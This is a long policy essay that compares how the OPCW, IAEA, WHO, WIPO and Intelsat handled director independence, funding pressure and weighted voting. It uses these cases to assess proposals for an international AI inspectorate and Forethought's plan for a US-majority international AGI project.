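A faster process would probably help both sides more than a stronger remedy. A charter could let two thirds of all members suspend a director on full pay, with a career deputy taking over at once. An independent panel would then have perhaps 60 days to decide whether the director had committed misconduct listed in the charter. If it found none, or missed the deadline, the director would return. Members could act in an emergency, but a state that wanted a friendlier director could only remove the current one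 temporarily and would not choose the replacement. The panel's judges would need to be in place already, appointed through a process that no single government can block.

### Which rules held under pressure

The IAEA's voting rules worked best. Because each member had one vote and none had a veto, the United States could not remove ElBaradei alone, and China and Russia could not block the finding against Iran. The ban on instructing staff held in 2003, when staff reported what they had found in Iraq. But it did little for Bustani, because the United States could press the governments that controlled his job instead of giving orders to the staff.

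The written protections for directors do not by themselves explain why the American campaign against Bustani succeeded and the one against ElBaradei failed. On paper ElBaradei was easier to stop, since twelve votes could block a reappointment while a dismissal took two thirds. He survived because other governments supported him, whereas most of those at the OPCW either voted with the United States or abstained. By 2005 the war had also shown that ElBaradei had been right about Iraq's nuclear program. This fits Lall's finding that formal rules are a poor guide to actual independence. A charter can still make it harder for governments to avoid taking a side, for example by counting abstentions as votes against a dismissal.

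The inspectors' right of entry failed most clearly. The Statute entitles them to access "at all times to all places and data" relevant to their work, but the agency cannot force Iran to let them in. It has even less power over the strongest states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons and does not require them to put all their nuclear plants under inspection. After Russian forces occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Grossi refused to blame Russia directly for violations of safety principles there. RUSI sees this as an effort to stay apolitical, though the agency also needed Russian consent to keep its staff at the plant. In September 2023 the General Conference passed a non-binding resolution criticizing the Russian military's conduct at Ukraine's nuclear sites.

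To be effective, an AI inspectorate would have to inspect the United States and China, which can both veto any penalty in the Security Council. It would therefore need penalties that take effect without the Council. Belfield's ban on chip imports by uncertified countries would be one, though it would be a weaker threat against a country that makes its own chips.

The two inspectorates provide much less evidence about runaway autonomy. OPCW members were able to remove a director within weeks, though unlawfully, and Iran was able to keep IAEA inspectors out for a year and a half. Neither body had anything that its members urgently needed or could not take back. Members might not control an AI inspectorate so easily if it held copies of companies' most advanced models or could switch off the companies' chips remotely.

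## Paying for independence: the World Health Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization

José Bustani said that the United States threatened to stop paying the OPCW if he stayed in office. The effect of such a threat depends on where a body gets its money. The World Health Organization (WHO), which sets health standards and coordinates the response to epidemics, gets most of its money from donations. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which runs international filing systems for patents and trademarks, earns nearly all its income from the people who use them. Both are UN agencies in Geneva, and both give each member state one vote and no veto, however much it pays.

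### How donors set priorities at the WHO

WHO members owe yearly dues on a UN scale based mainly on the size of their economies, according to WHO's *Assessed contributions*. These dues supplied 13% of the agency's income in 2025. The WHO received $3.1 billion that year, 83% of it in voluntary contributions, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*. Only 8% of the voluntary contributions to the program budget were flexible or restricted only to a broad theme. Donors earmarked the rest, about $2.3 billion, or roughly three quarters of the agency's income, for narrower purposes.

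The World Health Assembly, in which all members sit, approves a budget every two years and divides it among priorities. Dues cover little of the budget, so most of these amounts are targets that depend on donations. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) reports the funding position in March 2025, including donations the agency still expected.

| Priority in the core budget | Amount the Assembly approved | Share funded |
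|---|---|---|
| Universal health coverage | $1,966 million | 108% |
| Protection from health emergencies | $1,214 million | 62% |
| Healthier populations | $438 million | 77% |
| Data, leadership and administration | $1,350 million | 86% |

The first priority includes most of the programs on particular diseases, which attract a lot of earmarked money. Even there, work to protect people from ruinous medical bills had only 44% of its budget. Work to prepare countries for health emergencies had 50% of its budget.

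A donor that wants more work on one disease can pay the WHO to hire people for it, and the staff cannot move the money to anything else. This lets the donor direct some of the WHO's work without a vote. The Gates Foundation is not a member, yet it gave the WHO $531 million in 2018–19, second only to the $893 million from the United States, according to figures quoted in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024).

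This power has limits, because a donor can only choose among activities the Assembly has approved and cannot stop work that others pay for. The staff also use flexible money to fill the gaps that donors leave. But this means a donor's choice affects how the WHO spends everyone's dues, and the WHO reports that it has too little flexible money to even out the funding. Ten contributors supplied 60% of the core budget's funds, so a few donors have a large influence on which activities are funded.

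In 2022 WHO members agreed to raise their dues in steps, from 16% of the budget in 2020–21 to half the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. They have since approved two increases of 20%, the second in May 2025, according to WHO (2025).

### The American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025 President Trump began the one year's notice that the United States, the WHO's largest payer, had to give before leaving. The US health department's (HHS) *Fact Sheet US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* dates the exit to 22 January 2026. It puts recent American payments at about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in donations. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) blames the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, and its inability to show independence from the political influence of its members, meaning members other than the United States.

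China is the donor most often suspected of influencing the WHO. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) mentions observers who thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an international emergency because it feared losing Chinese donations. That explanation is doubtful. China is now the largest payer of dues, but its donations were still low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). The WHO would have had enough reason for caution regardless of China's payments, because it needed China's data on the outbreak and its permission to send experts, much as the IAEA needed Russia's consent to stay at Zaporizhzhia.

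The United States stopped funding the WHO a year before it left. It did not pay its dues for 2024 or 2025, leaving a debt of $278 million, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. The WHO lowered the dues it expected for the two years from $1,148 million to $887 million, and lost another $259 million in unspent American donations. Together, these losses were less than 8% of a two-year budget of $6.8 billion.

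The damage was much larger than that share suggests. In March 2025 the core budget was 96% funded on paper, but the WHO was $317 million short of what it needed to pay its existing staff that year. Donors had tied much of the money to particular work, so the WHO could not use it to pay people whose programs no donor had chosen. It could use dues to pay them, but the United States had owed more than a fifth of those dues. Restrictions on travel, purchasing and hiring, along with early retirement, were expected to save only $148 million.

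The WHO then cut its planned core budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. *WHO Cutting Up to 25% of Staff by June 2026* (Fletcher, 2025) reported that 2,371 people would leave by mid-2026, about a quarter of the 9,457 employed at the end of 2024. The agency abolished 1,282 posts, and the Geneva headquarters was to lose 28% of its staff. According to The New Arab's *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026, document shows*, a WHO spokesperson put the overall reduction at up to 22%, depending on how many vacancies the agency filled. These staff figures exclude consultants and other contractors, who filled the equivalent of more than 8,000 full-time jobs in 2024, so it is hard to tell how much capacity the WHO lost.

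Some of the effects are clear from WHO's *Results Report 2024*, which says the agency scaled back laboratory support, training and deployments in 2025, and that 66% of countries reported disruptions to disease surveillance. In May 2026 an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda became an international emergency. That month Britain told WHO's Executive Board it was concerned that the emergencies program did not have enough resources. Donors had funded this priority least before the crisis.

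But the WHO survived. UN News (2026) reported that it had raised about 85% of its new core budget by February 2026, and that Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told the board the organization would have been in a far worse position without the higher dues. In September Tedros said the budget was balanced and there would be no second round of cuts, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

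Members had little leverage over the United States. The WHO's constitution has no provision for leaving, but the United States reserved the right to leave when it joined in 1948, on condition that it first met its financial obligations. Members therefore still treat it as a member. In May 2026 they agreed to suspend its vote from May 2027 unless it pays about $280 million, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. Losing the vote makes no difference to a government that has stopped attending. Returning might not cost much either, since seven Soviet-bloc countries that walked out in 1949 and 1950 later came back after paying a fraction of what they owed.

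The United States gained little by leaving the WHO. Its departure made the organization smaller, but it did not remove Tedros or give Washington a say in the reforms that followed. A threat to leave is probably most useful before a government carries it out, while the staff and the other members still hope to prevent the departure.

The 2022 plan to raise dues would not have prevented this kind of harm. Higher dues give donors less power to direct spending, because the staff can spend dues on anything the Assembly has approved. But if dues cover half the core budget and one member owes 22% of them, the budget loses 11% if that member leaves, all of it flexible money.

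### WIPO's income from patents and trademarks

An inventor who wants patents in several countries can file one application through WIPO under the Patent Cooperation Treaty instead of starting separately in each country. A similar system covers trademarks. In the 2010s, fees from these services supplied about 95% of WIPO's income, with around three quarters coming from patent applications alone. Member states contributed about 18 million Swiss francs a year. The United States, in the highest class of payers, owed about 1.1 million francs, or roughly a third of one percent of WIPO's income.

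That left Washington with a weak financial threat when it fell out with Francis Gurry, an Australian lawyer who became director general in 2008. WIPO had sent computers and related equipment to the patent offices of North Korea and Iran, both under UN sanctions, and this became public in 2012. The North Korean shipment was revealed after an American bank blocked a payment for it. WIPO described the shipments as ordinary technical assistance. Members of Congress demanded an explanation and talked of withholding money, but WIPO did not let two senior officials testify.

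Two outside reviewers appointed by WIPO concluded that American export law did not bind an international organization, but they could not understand how WIPO had convinced itself that most members would support the shipments. The Security Council's sanctions committees found no breach of UN sanctions. WIPO had already decided to stop supplying computer hardware to any country. Criticism from Congress seems to have contributed to that decision, though embarrassment probably mattered more than the risk of losing the American contribution, which WIPO could have replaced with a few days' fees.

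James Pooley, an American deputy director general, later made allegations against Gurry personally. In 2014 he accused Gurry of being involved in secretly collecting staff members' DNA to find out who had written anonymous letters, and of steering a contract to a company run by an acquaintance. In 2016 the UN's internal investigators reported no evidence that Gurry had taken part in collecting the samples, but they concluded that he had influenced the contract in breach of the purchasing rules, and recommended that members consider action. The chairs of WIPO's governing bodies closed the case without disciplining Gurry, who denied wrongdoing and served out a second six-year term.

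By then, US law required the State Department to withhold 15% of its contribution to any UN agency that did not protect whistleblowers properly. For WIPO, that 15% was about 170,000 francs a year, out of an income of more than 350 million. The same rule could have hurt an agency that depended on American dues.

WIPO's members did have a stronger financial tool, but they had to use it together. They approve the budget and set the fees, though they supply little of the money. In 2007 they failed to agree on a new budget during a dispute over Gurry's predecessor, Kamil Idris, whom an internal audit had accused of misstating his age. The dispute put pressure on Idris, who agreed that November to leave a year early. It did not close the patent system, and WIPO could have kept operating because its rules carry the previous year's budget forward if members don't adopt a new one.

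When Gurry's second term was ending in 2020, the United States sought influence through the election of his successor rather than through funding. China's candidate was Wang Binying, a deputy director general with long experience at WIPO. American officials campaigned hard against her, arguing that a country they accused of stealing intellectual property should not lead the agency that handles unpublished patent applications. China accused the United States of pressuring other governments. In March the 83-member committee that nominates the director general chose Daren Tang, the head of Singapore's patent office, by 55 votes to 28, and the full membership approved him in May.

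The United States had one of those 83 votes and needed 41 others to win. It got more than 41, which suggests that many governments shared its objection or did not want to offend it. Fee income had protected a director accused of misconduct from one angry government, but it did not keep the great powers out of the contest to replace him. That contest may even be fiercer when a body is well funded and no member can cut off its money, since choosing the director is one of the few ways left to influence it.

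### What a threat to stop paying is worth

To see the difference between the two agencies, suppose a body spends 100 a year and one member pays 25 of it.

If the body has no reserve, the member's departure costs it 25 at once and every year afterwards. It must cut a quarter of its work, or the other members must raise their payments by a third, from 75 to 100. The others would save 25 a year by giving in to the threat, so they might concede up to that much. They might concede even more if, as at the WHO, the lost money was the only part of the budget that staff could reallocate.

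A reserve of 50 would let the body replace the member's share for two years. The threat would be worth nothing during those two years, and then up to 25 a year as before. But the other members would have time to adjust. If they raised their payments by about 15.5% at the start of the second year and again at the start of the third, they would be paying 100 a year by the time the reserve would otherwise have run out, and the body would have used only 38 of the 50. An inspectorate with such a reserve could also finish an investigation the member disliked before it had to dismiss any staff.

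In the third case, 90 of the 100 comes from fees and only 10 from members. If the member still owes a quarter of the dues, it can withhold only 2.5. The other members can cover that amount with the same one-third increase in their dues, which now costs them 2.5 in total instead of 25.

| Arrangement | Loss if the member stops paying | What the body has if every member stops paying |
|---|---|---|
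| No reserve | 25 a year, at once | Nothing |
| Reserve of 50 | Nothing for two years, then 25 a year | Enough for six months |
| 90 from fees | 2.5 a year | 90 a year |

The last column shows how this protection weakens the members' collective control. With no reserve, the members together can close a body that exceeds its powers. With fee income, all the members together can withhold only 10, less than the single member could withhold in the first case. The size of the reserve matters for the same reason. A reserve of 200, or two years of spending, would replace the departing member's share for eight years, but it would also let the body ignore its entire membership for two years.

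Fees do not always remove a large state's leverage. If companies in the member's territory pay a quarter of the fees and its government can stop them, the organization loses 22.5 in fees plus 2.5 in dues, which is 25 again. WIPO had some exposure to this risk, since applicants from the United States filed more than a quarter of international patent applications in the early 2010s and their fees made up about a fifth of its income. But a threat by the United States to leave the patent treaty would have been hard to believe, because American inventors would have lost a service they wanted.

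### Proposals for funding an AI body

Curl reviewed the budgets of twenty international organizations to estimate what one for AI would cost. A scientific panel might need $5 million to $50 million a year, a body that enforced standards $50 million to $500 million, and a joint research program $1 billion to $10 billion. He considers dues, donations and earned income, and suggests as a rule of thumb that the body should be able to perform its core functions even if it lost every voluntary contribution. He thinks this matters especially for AI, since any decision that seems to help either the United States or China will probably anger the other. The WHO would fail this test badly, and the test itself is too weak, because the United States stopped paying the WHO its dues as well as its donations.

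Curl suggests basing dues on how much each member benefits. The International Maritime Organization charges by the tonnage of a country's merchant fleet, and the WTO by its share of trade. If an AI body charged by computing power or the size of a country's AI industry, the United States and China would pay most of the dues, so their threats to stop paying would carry the most weight. Curl would cap each member's contribution, and a cap of 10% would cut the threat in the example from 25 to 10. He also suggests separating payment from voting. The IMF ties votes to contributions, but the European physics laboratory CERN gives each member one vote.

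Curl wants both flexibility and penalties for members that fail to pay. CERN suspended Greece's fees during the country's debt crisis in 2011 so that Greece could keep funding its own research institutes. A member that simply refused to pay could lose its vote or its access to the AI body's evaluations, computing power or emergency help. Withdrawing services would be a stronger penalty than the one the WHO is using, but mainly against countries that need those services, and the leading AI powers would need them least.

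He also recommends rules on earmarking that the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas proposed. A project would need a minimum number of donors, no donor could supply more than a set share of a program's budget, and the body would decide in advance which conditions it would accept. For example, it might accept money restricted to vaccines, but not money restricted to vaccines made in the donor's country. These rules would make it harder for one government to control a program by funding it. They would do less to correct the imbalance at the WHO, where many donors prefer the same kind of work and leave the same areas underfunded.

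Curl suggests earning income by charging AI companies for audits. If member states required about 45 leading companies to buy an audit at about $200,000 each, the fees would bring in roughly $10 million a year. That is between 2% and 20% of his estimated budget for a body that enforces standards, so the body would be far less independent than WIPO. To cover 90% of the budget, each company would have to pay between $1 million and $10 million. Curl notes that listed American companies already spend an average of $2.2 million on complying with one financial reporting law, so the lower figure looks realistic. With a flat fee, no company would supply much more than 2% of the income. But the fees would depend on national laws requiring the audits, and a government that repealed its law would end all its companies' payments at once, without losing anything it wanted.

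Harris and Deb argued in a 2024 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, that governments were moving too slowly and that one or more philanthropic donors should give tens of millions of dollars for an interim institution. It would employ 50 to 60 experts for three years to help governments write compatible AI rules, develop standards and test a global licensing system. The UN could then take it over. Their main precedent was Ted Turner's gift of $1 billion to UN causes in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. The UN set up its own office and a joint committee to oversee how it used the money, and Harris and Deb suggested studying that arrangement.

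Private money could free a new body from governments during the years when it is easiest to stop. But Harris and Deb admit that philanthropic wealth is "never apolitical" and that the funders would need checks on their power. They leave the design of those checks largely open. Deb worked for a possible funder, the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization created by eBay's founder. Even if the donors paid for all three years in advance, by the third year the staff would need either a new grant or a UN decision to adopt them, so they would have a reason to please whoever could provide it. The donors might also have chosen the first director and priorities before any government had a say, and an organization is hard to redesign once it is running.

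### If a joint developer sold AI services

The bodies in these proposals would mostly study or regulate AI. A joint developer would need far more money, and Curl doubts that governments could match what private companies spend on computing. The developer could most obviously pay for its models by selling access to them. If sales went well, it would be in the third position in the example, except that its income could grow each time it built a more capable system. It would also have a commercial reason to release models early.

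WIPO's example suggests that members could keep some control by separating the developer's power to earn money from its permission to spend it. The treaty could require all sales revenue to go into an account that the developer's managers cannot draw on without an approved budget. Any surplus would go back to the members or into a reserve that they control. Even if the business were profitable, the managers would still need the members' consent to buy more chips.

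When WIPO's members don't approve a budget, the previous year's spending carries forward. This is harmless when the money pays for processing patents, but an AI developer might be able to train a dangerous new model with last year's budget. The treaty could instead let the AI body keep paying for staff, security and the monitoring of existing systems, while barring it from starting new training or buying more chips. The treaty should also require a sizable minority, perhaps a quarter of the members, to block a budget, so that a single member can't hold it up.

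A developer's independence also depends on where it keeps its money. The bank that blocked WIPO's payment for the North Korean equipment was following American sanctions rules, which apply to most payments in dollars. If a developer kept its revenue in one country's banks, that country's government could freeze it, whatever voting rules the treaty set. Spreading the money among several countries and currencies would reduce that risk, but the members would have to agree on the split before the first sale.

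## Intelsat and the proposal to copy it for advanced AI

Governments have jointly built an advanced technology and sold services from it before. Intelsat, founded in 1964, ran the first global network of communications satellites, which carried telephone calls and television between continents. Its members put up the money, earned a return on it and voted roughly in proportion to their shares. In January 2026 Forethought proposed Intelsat as the model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The United States had a majority of Intelsat's votes at the start and would have one in the AGI project too, so the other members' protection depends on which decisions need more than a simple majority.

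### The American majority of 1964

The American member of Intelsat was a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in 1962, and Comsat was formed in February 1963 with a mandate to set up a global system together with other countries, according to the company's own history (COMSAT 1978). Three US agencies oversaw American membership and instructed Comsat on how to represent the country, according to *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office.

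Eleven countries first joined Intelsat under explicitly temporary rules, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member's quota set its share of the costs, its share of the satellites and its votes on the governing committee. The agreement gave Comsat 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each, and set aside the remaining 18.4% for fifteen other countries. Later members would reduce existing quotas proportionally, but their initial quotas could total no more than 17%, so new members could not push Comsat below 50.6%.

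An ordinary decision needed a majority of the votes cast. Comsat held 61 points, so it could pass one alone, provided that other members holding at least 8.5 points attended the meeting. Britain, with 8.4, could not meet that requirement by itself. Fourteen listed subjects needed wider support, including the type of satellite, the main categories of the budget, large contracts, launches, charges to users and Comsat's own pay as manager. On these, the supporters of a decision had to hold at least 12.5 points more than the largest member, so with Comsat at 61 they needed 73.5.

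The other members could not reach 73.5 points without Comsat, so it had a veto. But Comsat also needed partners with 12.5 points, for example Britain and France. The five next largest members (Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Australia) could block Comsat if they stayed together, because they held 27.1 points and left it only 11.9 to draw on. Comsat's position improved if the committee had not approved a budget item, contract or launch for the first global network within 60 days. It then needed only 8.5 points from partners, and blocking it took the seven next largest members.

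Comsat also managed Intelsat. It drafted the annual budget, recommended which satellites to build, chose most contractors and signed contracts in its own name. *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) gives the contract for the Intelsat IV satellites as an example. So the largest owner prepared the proposals that the others voted on. The agreement gave the other members some protection. When bids were comparable in quality, price and timing, Comsat had to try to spread the work among members' countries in rough proportion to their quotas. Members could also use inventions from most work that Intelsat paid for without paying royalties, but only for the satellite system itself.

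### What the other members won in 1971

Abbott Washburn, who took part for the United States in the talks on Intelsat's permanent rules, recalled in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had about 69 members by then and that they wanted an international organization, not an American-dominated one. Comsat's role was one of the main questions, and Washburn thought the talks took so long partly because of disagreement over how far the United States would go.

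The interim agreement gave the other members an occasion to ask for more. It required a report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, followed by a conference, and it promised that every member could help decide general policy under any new rules. But the other members did not have the votes to impose new terms. According to the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), the new agreement could take effect only after two thirds of the members, representing two thirds of the quotas, had accepted it, so the United States could have blocked it.

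Most of the pressure on the United States therefore came from outside the voting rules. An international telephone call needs a ground station at each end, so American satellites would have earned little without foreign partners. European governments were also considering their own satellites, while the United States wanted a single global system. But the United States had leverage too, because Europe still depended on American rockets to launch such satellites.

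A letter in the State Department's historical records shows how much the United States and the Europeans cared about one voting rule. Members planning a separate international system would have to consult Intelsat's Assembly, which would recommend for or against it. The United States held that the finding was negative unless two thirds of the votes favored the system. On the other reading, a negative finding also required two thirds of the votes. The difference mattered to the Europeans because the United States had told them what it would do if the Assembly found against them.

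The permanent *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. Until then, the interim rules stayed in force and Comsat kept its majority.

Under the new rules, each member's investment share followed its use of the satellites, so the American share would fall as other countries sent more traffic. Most domestic traffic earned no votes, which kept Comsat from gaining power by routing calls within the United States through Intelsat. No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the board divided any excess equally among the other governors.

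The board had about twenty governors, and sometimes a few more for regional groups of small members. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. If Comsat held the full 40%, it needed at least three other governors with nearly 27% between them to pass a proposal the first way. The others could not reach two thirds without Comsat, but they could still pass a decision the second way unless at least three of them sided with Comsat.

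Comsat gave up its position as manager more slowly, under a new six-year management contract. At first, an international secretary general could observe its major contract negotiations but had no power to supervise it. A director general had to take over by the end of 1976, with Comsat reporting to the new office until its contract ended. The board appointed the director general, subject to confirmation by an Assembly in which every country had one vote, and could dismiss the director general for cause without asking the Assembly.

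The smaller members thus gained a say in who ran the organization and the power to stop Comsat from running it alone. They gained less control over daily business, because the Assembly's role in policy was mostly advisory and larger investors still had more votes on the board.

The United States may have found these terms easier to accept because the agreement did not apply to separate satellites that members used solely for national security. A similar exception in an AGI project would let each member train its most dangerous systems outside the rules.

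### Privatization

By 2000 Intelsat had 144 members, according to *Open Access to Monopoly Cable Platforms*, and Comsat's share had fallen to roughly a fifth. GAO links the move to privatize Intelsat to the competition that developed in the 1990s. Many members thought the organization's intergovernmental structure and their duty to serve everyone at non-discriminatory prices made it hard to compete.

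The United States also applied pressure through its own law. The US Code's *General criteria to ensure a pro-competitive privatization of INTELSAT and Inmarsat* set a deadline of 1 April 2001 and called for a public share offering that would substantially reduce the former members' ownership. It made these criteria part of American licensing decisions. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and financial assets to a private company, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004). The FCC, the US communications regulator, records that Comsat, by then part of the defense company Lockheed Martin, stopped being the American member on 18 July.

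Although its fifth of the shares did not give it a veto on Intelsat's board, the United States could still set conditions for access to its market. An AGI project would face the same kind of pressure, because many of its customers, and probably the companies building its models, would be subject to American law whatever the treaty's voting rules.

### An "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill also posted the proposal as *My favourite version of an international AGI project*.

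Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and the note suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as examples. Like Comsat, the contractor would probably be American and know more about the work than its supervising board.

The project would issue equity, and countries would vote in proportion to what they held. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had neither trained frontier models without permission nor attacked members. The project would divide half of that 10% equally among those countries and the other half by population. It would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries would get votes. Countries with more than 1% of the investment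 would have seats on the board.

*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought's introduction to this work, describes a project that the United States would run day to day, with other countries getting real influence over a relatively small number of decisions. Forethought expects this arrangement to make the project easier to agree on and less bureaucratic, while keeping most of the benefits of sharing control.

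Routine decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the vote, could pass or block any of them alone.

Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and, according to the main text, the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Its three examples are which goals developers train the AI to follow, whether to release model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and whether to deploy a model. A draft treaty in the appendix adds several more, including the choice of company, amendments to the treaty and enforcement of its rules.

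Neither list includes the budget or the choice of the project's head. The draft treaty does not mention a head, so the United States could presumably create the post and fill it by simple majority. The proposal also gives other members less say over the budget than they had at Intelsat in 1964, when Comsat held 61% but still needed partners to approve spending.

The lists also omit decisions to start or pause training. MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly partly so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion. Yet the United States could order a pause alone, and the other members could not order one without US support even if they all agreed. The draft's only other route to a pause is a safety policy that could require one in advance, but that policy would need two thirds of the votes, so the United States could veto it.

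The ban on outside training has a similar gap. Under the draft treaty, a member may train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations only if the project approves and the member accepts checks that the model cannot do much AI research. Neither giving approval nor changing the threshold is on the list of major decisions. The United States could therefore approve a training run by an American company, or raise the threshold so that the company no longer needed approval. If the other members thought this broke the treaty, they would need two thirds of the votes to enforce it, and the United States could block them.

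### When the United States would need no partners

If all members vote their shares, the two-thirds rule gives the other members real influence. The United States would need almost 15 more percentage points, and the other founders hold exactly 15. The nine founders together would hold 67%, just over two thirds, so if even one founder with an average share voted no, the United States would need support from newer members.

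But companies' shares carry no votes, so the total would fall to 78 points once companies and individuals had bought 22 of the 23 points for sale. The United States, with 52 points, has two thirds by itself whenever the votes cast add up to 78 points or fewer.

It is also unclear whether the reserved 10% carries votes. The note ties votes to equity, which suggests it does, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, not for other countries in good standing. Most of these countries would also lack a seat on the board. If nearly every country qualified, India and China would each receive about 0.9% from the reserve, just under the 1% needed for a seat, and the others less.

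| Who votes | Total votes | American share | What the United States needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 52% | 14.7 more points |
| Countries hold all 23 points for sale; the reserve does not vote | 90 | 58% | 8 more points |
| Companies and individuals hold 22 points; the reserve votes | 78 | 67% | No partner |
| Founders only | 67 | 78% | No partner |

The last row could describe the project's first day, before it has sold any shares. Even if the reserve voted from the start, the total would be only 77. The United States would keep its two thirds until other countries had bought more than 1 point, or more than 11 if the reserve did not vote.

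These figures assume that the rule requires two thirds of the votes cast. Suppose it instead requires two thirds of all the equity, companies bought all 23 points, and the reserve did not vote. The founders would have the only 67 votes and would need 66.7 of them, so any founder with more than a third of a point could block every major decision. The treaty would have to specify which threshold applies.

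If the United States held two thirds of the votes, the only check on it in the main text's voting rules would be that at least six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision. The United States would therefore need the support of five of the other eight. Even with the other four Five Eyes members, it would need at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and those four could block a decision by voting together.

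The draft treaty leaves out the founders' condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. This may be an oversight, since the appendix is meant to set out the same proposal in more detail. But amendments count as major decisions, so the United States could change the treaty, including its voting rules, alone on the first day.

Intelsat's interim rule would avoid this. It required a fixed number of points beyond the largest member's votes, so sales to companies could not remove the need for partners. With a margin of 12.5 points, the United States would need 12.5 of the other founders' 15 points on the first day, and any two founders with average shares could block it. As other countries bought equity, the United States would have more potential partners.

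MacAskill also suggests technical checks outside the voting rules. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers, half of which would be in the United States. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to decrypt them. Dividing the weights would protect a stored model better than one already running, because the computers running a model need usable weights.

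### Would the United States accept less?

MacAskill defends the American majority on the assumption that the project could not succeed without the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence. The likely alternative is that the United States develops AGI alone, through its government or its companies. His argument fits Stone's account of the IMF as a bargain between a leading state and weaker ones.

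MacAskill expects the United States to gain from joining. Other countries would share the cost, supply researchers and give it priority for advanced chips. They could also press it to join. For example, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that make the most advanced chips, or several countries could threaten to close their markets or build their own AGI project. MacAskill accepts that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he thinks governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close. He also thinks the threats would not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little by joining.

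Intelsat's early history supports part of this argument. The United States joined with a majority, and other countries accepted that majority because they wanted the satellites. But in 1971 the United States accepted a 40% cap and a rule that could let the other members overrule it. The stakes would be higher with AGI, but the United States might still accept less than 52%. The chip-producing founders may have enough leverage to ask that the budget and the project's head be added to the list of major decisions.

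The other founders would also pay a lot for their limited influence. MacAskill projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A founder with an average share, about 1.9%, would owe around $19 billion for a run of that size, and its vote would never affect a routine decision. MacAskill answers that countries that stayed out would have even less control over AGI and might end up with no power.

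The proposal also copies Intelsat in starting with temporary rules. Members would agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought argues in *AGI and World Government* that people will design better institutions with more time to think and AI to help them. The draft does not specify what would happen if the members failed to agree by the deadline. If the temporary rules continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States could keep its majority by refusing to change them.

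The United States would also have less reason to compromise than in 1971. Intelsat needed foreign ground stations and customers for as long as it operated, but a country with AGI might soon not need foreign researchers or even foreign chip suppliers. Intelsat's shares changed with members' use of the system, whereas Forethought wants fixed voting weights. It worries that after AGI a country could rapidly increase its population, perhaps with digital citizens, to gain power under a rule of one person, one vote. Fixed weights would prevent that, but they would also keep the American share from falling as other countries used AGI more. The other founders would therefore be safer insisting on strong protections at the start than relying on a later negotiation.

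### Doubts and objections

MacAskill presents the proposal as work in progress and says its details are almost certainly wrong. He worries about how unusual such a project would be, about bureaucracy and poor decisions, and about concentrating more power than well-regulated private companies would have. Since first writing the note, he has become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI follow its intended goals.

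He also concedes that the plan leaves most of the world's population unrepresented. Forethought argues that the largest gain comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while extending representation from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. Forethought also cites a 24-country survey in which 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

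By that measure, though, an American project under a working democracy would already provide most of the gain. The other founders would be most useful if American democracy failed, because they could oppose an authoritarian government in Washington. But that government would still control the budget, the management and every other routine decision. If the treaty kept the founders' condition, its partners could block a model's deployment or a change to its goals, but their votes could not stop its training. The shut-off switches, which MacAskill doubts the United States would accept, are therefore more important to the plan than they would seem from its voting rules alone.

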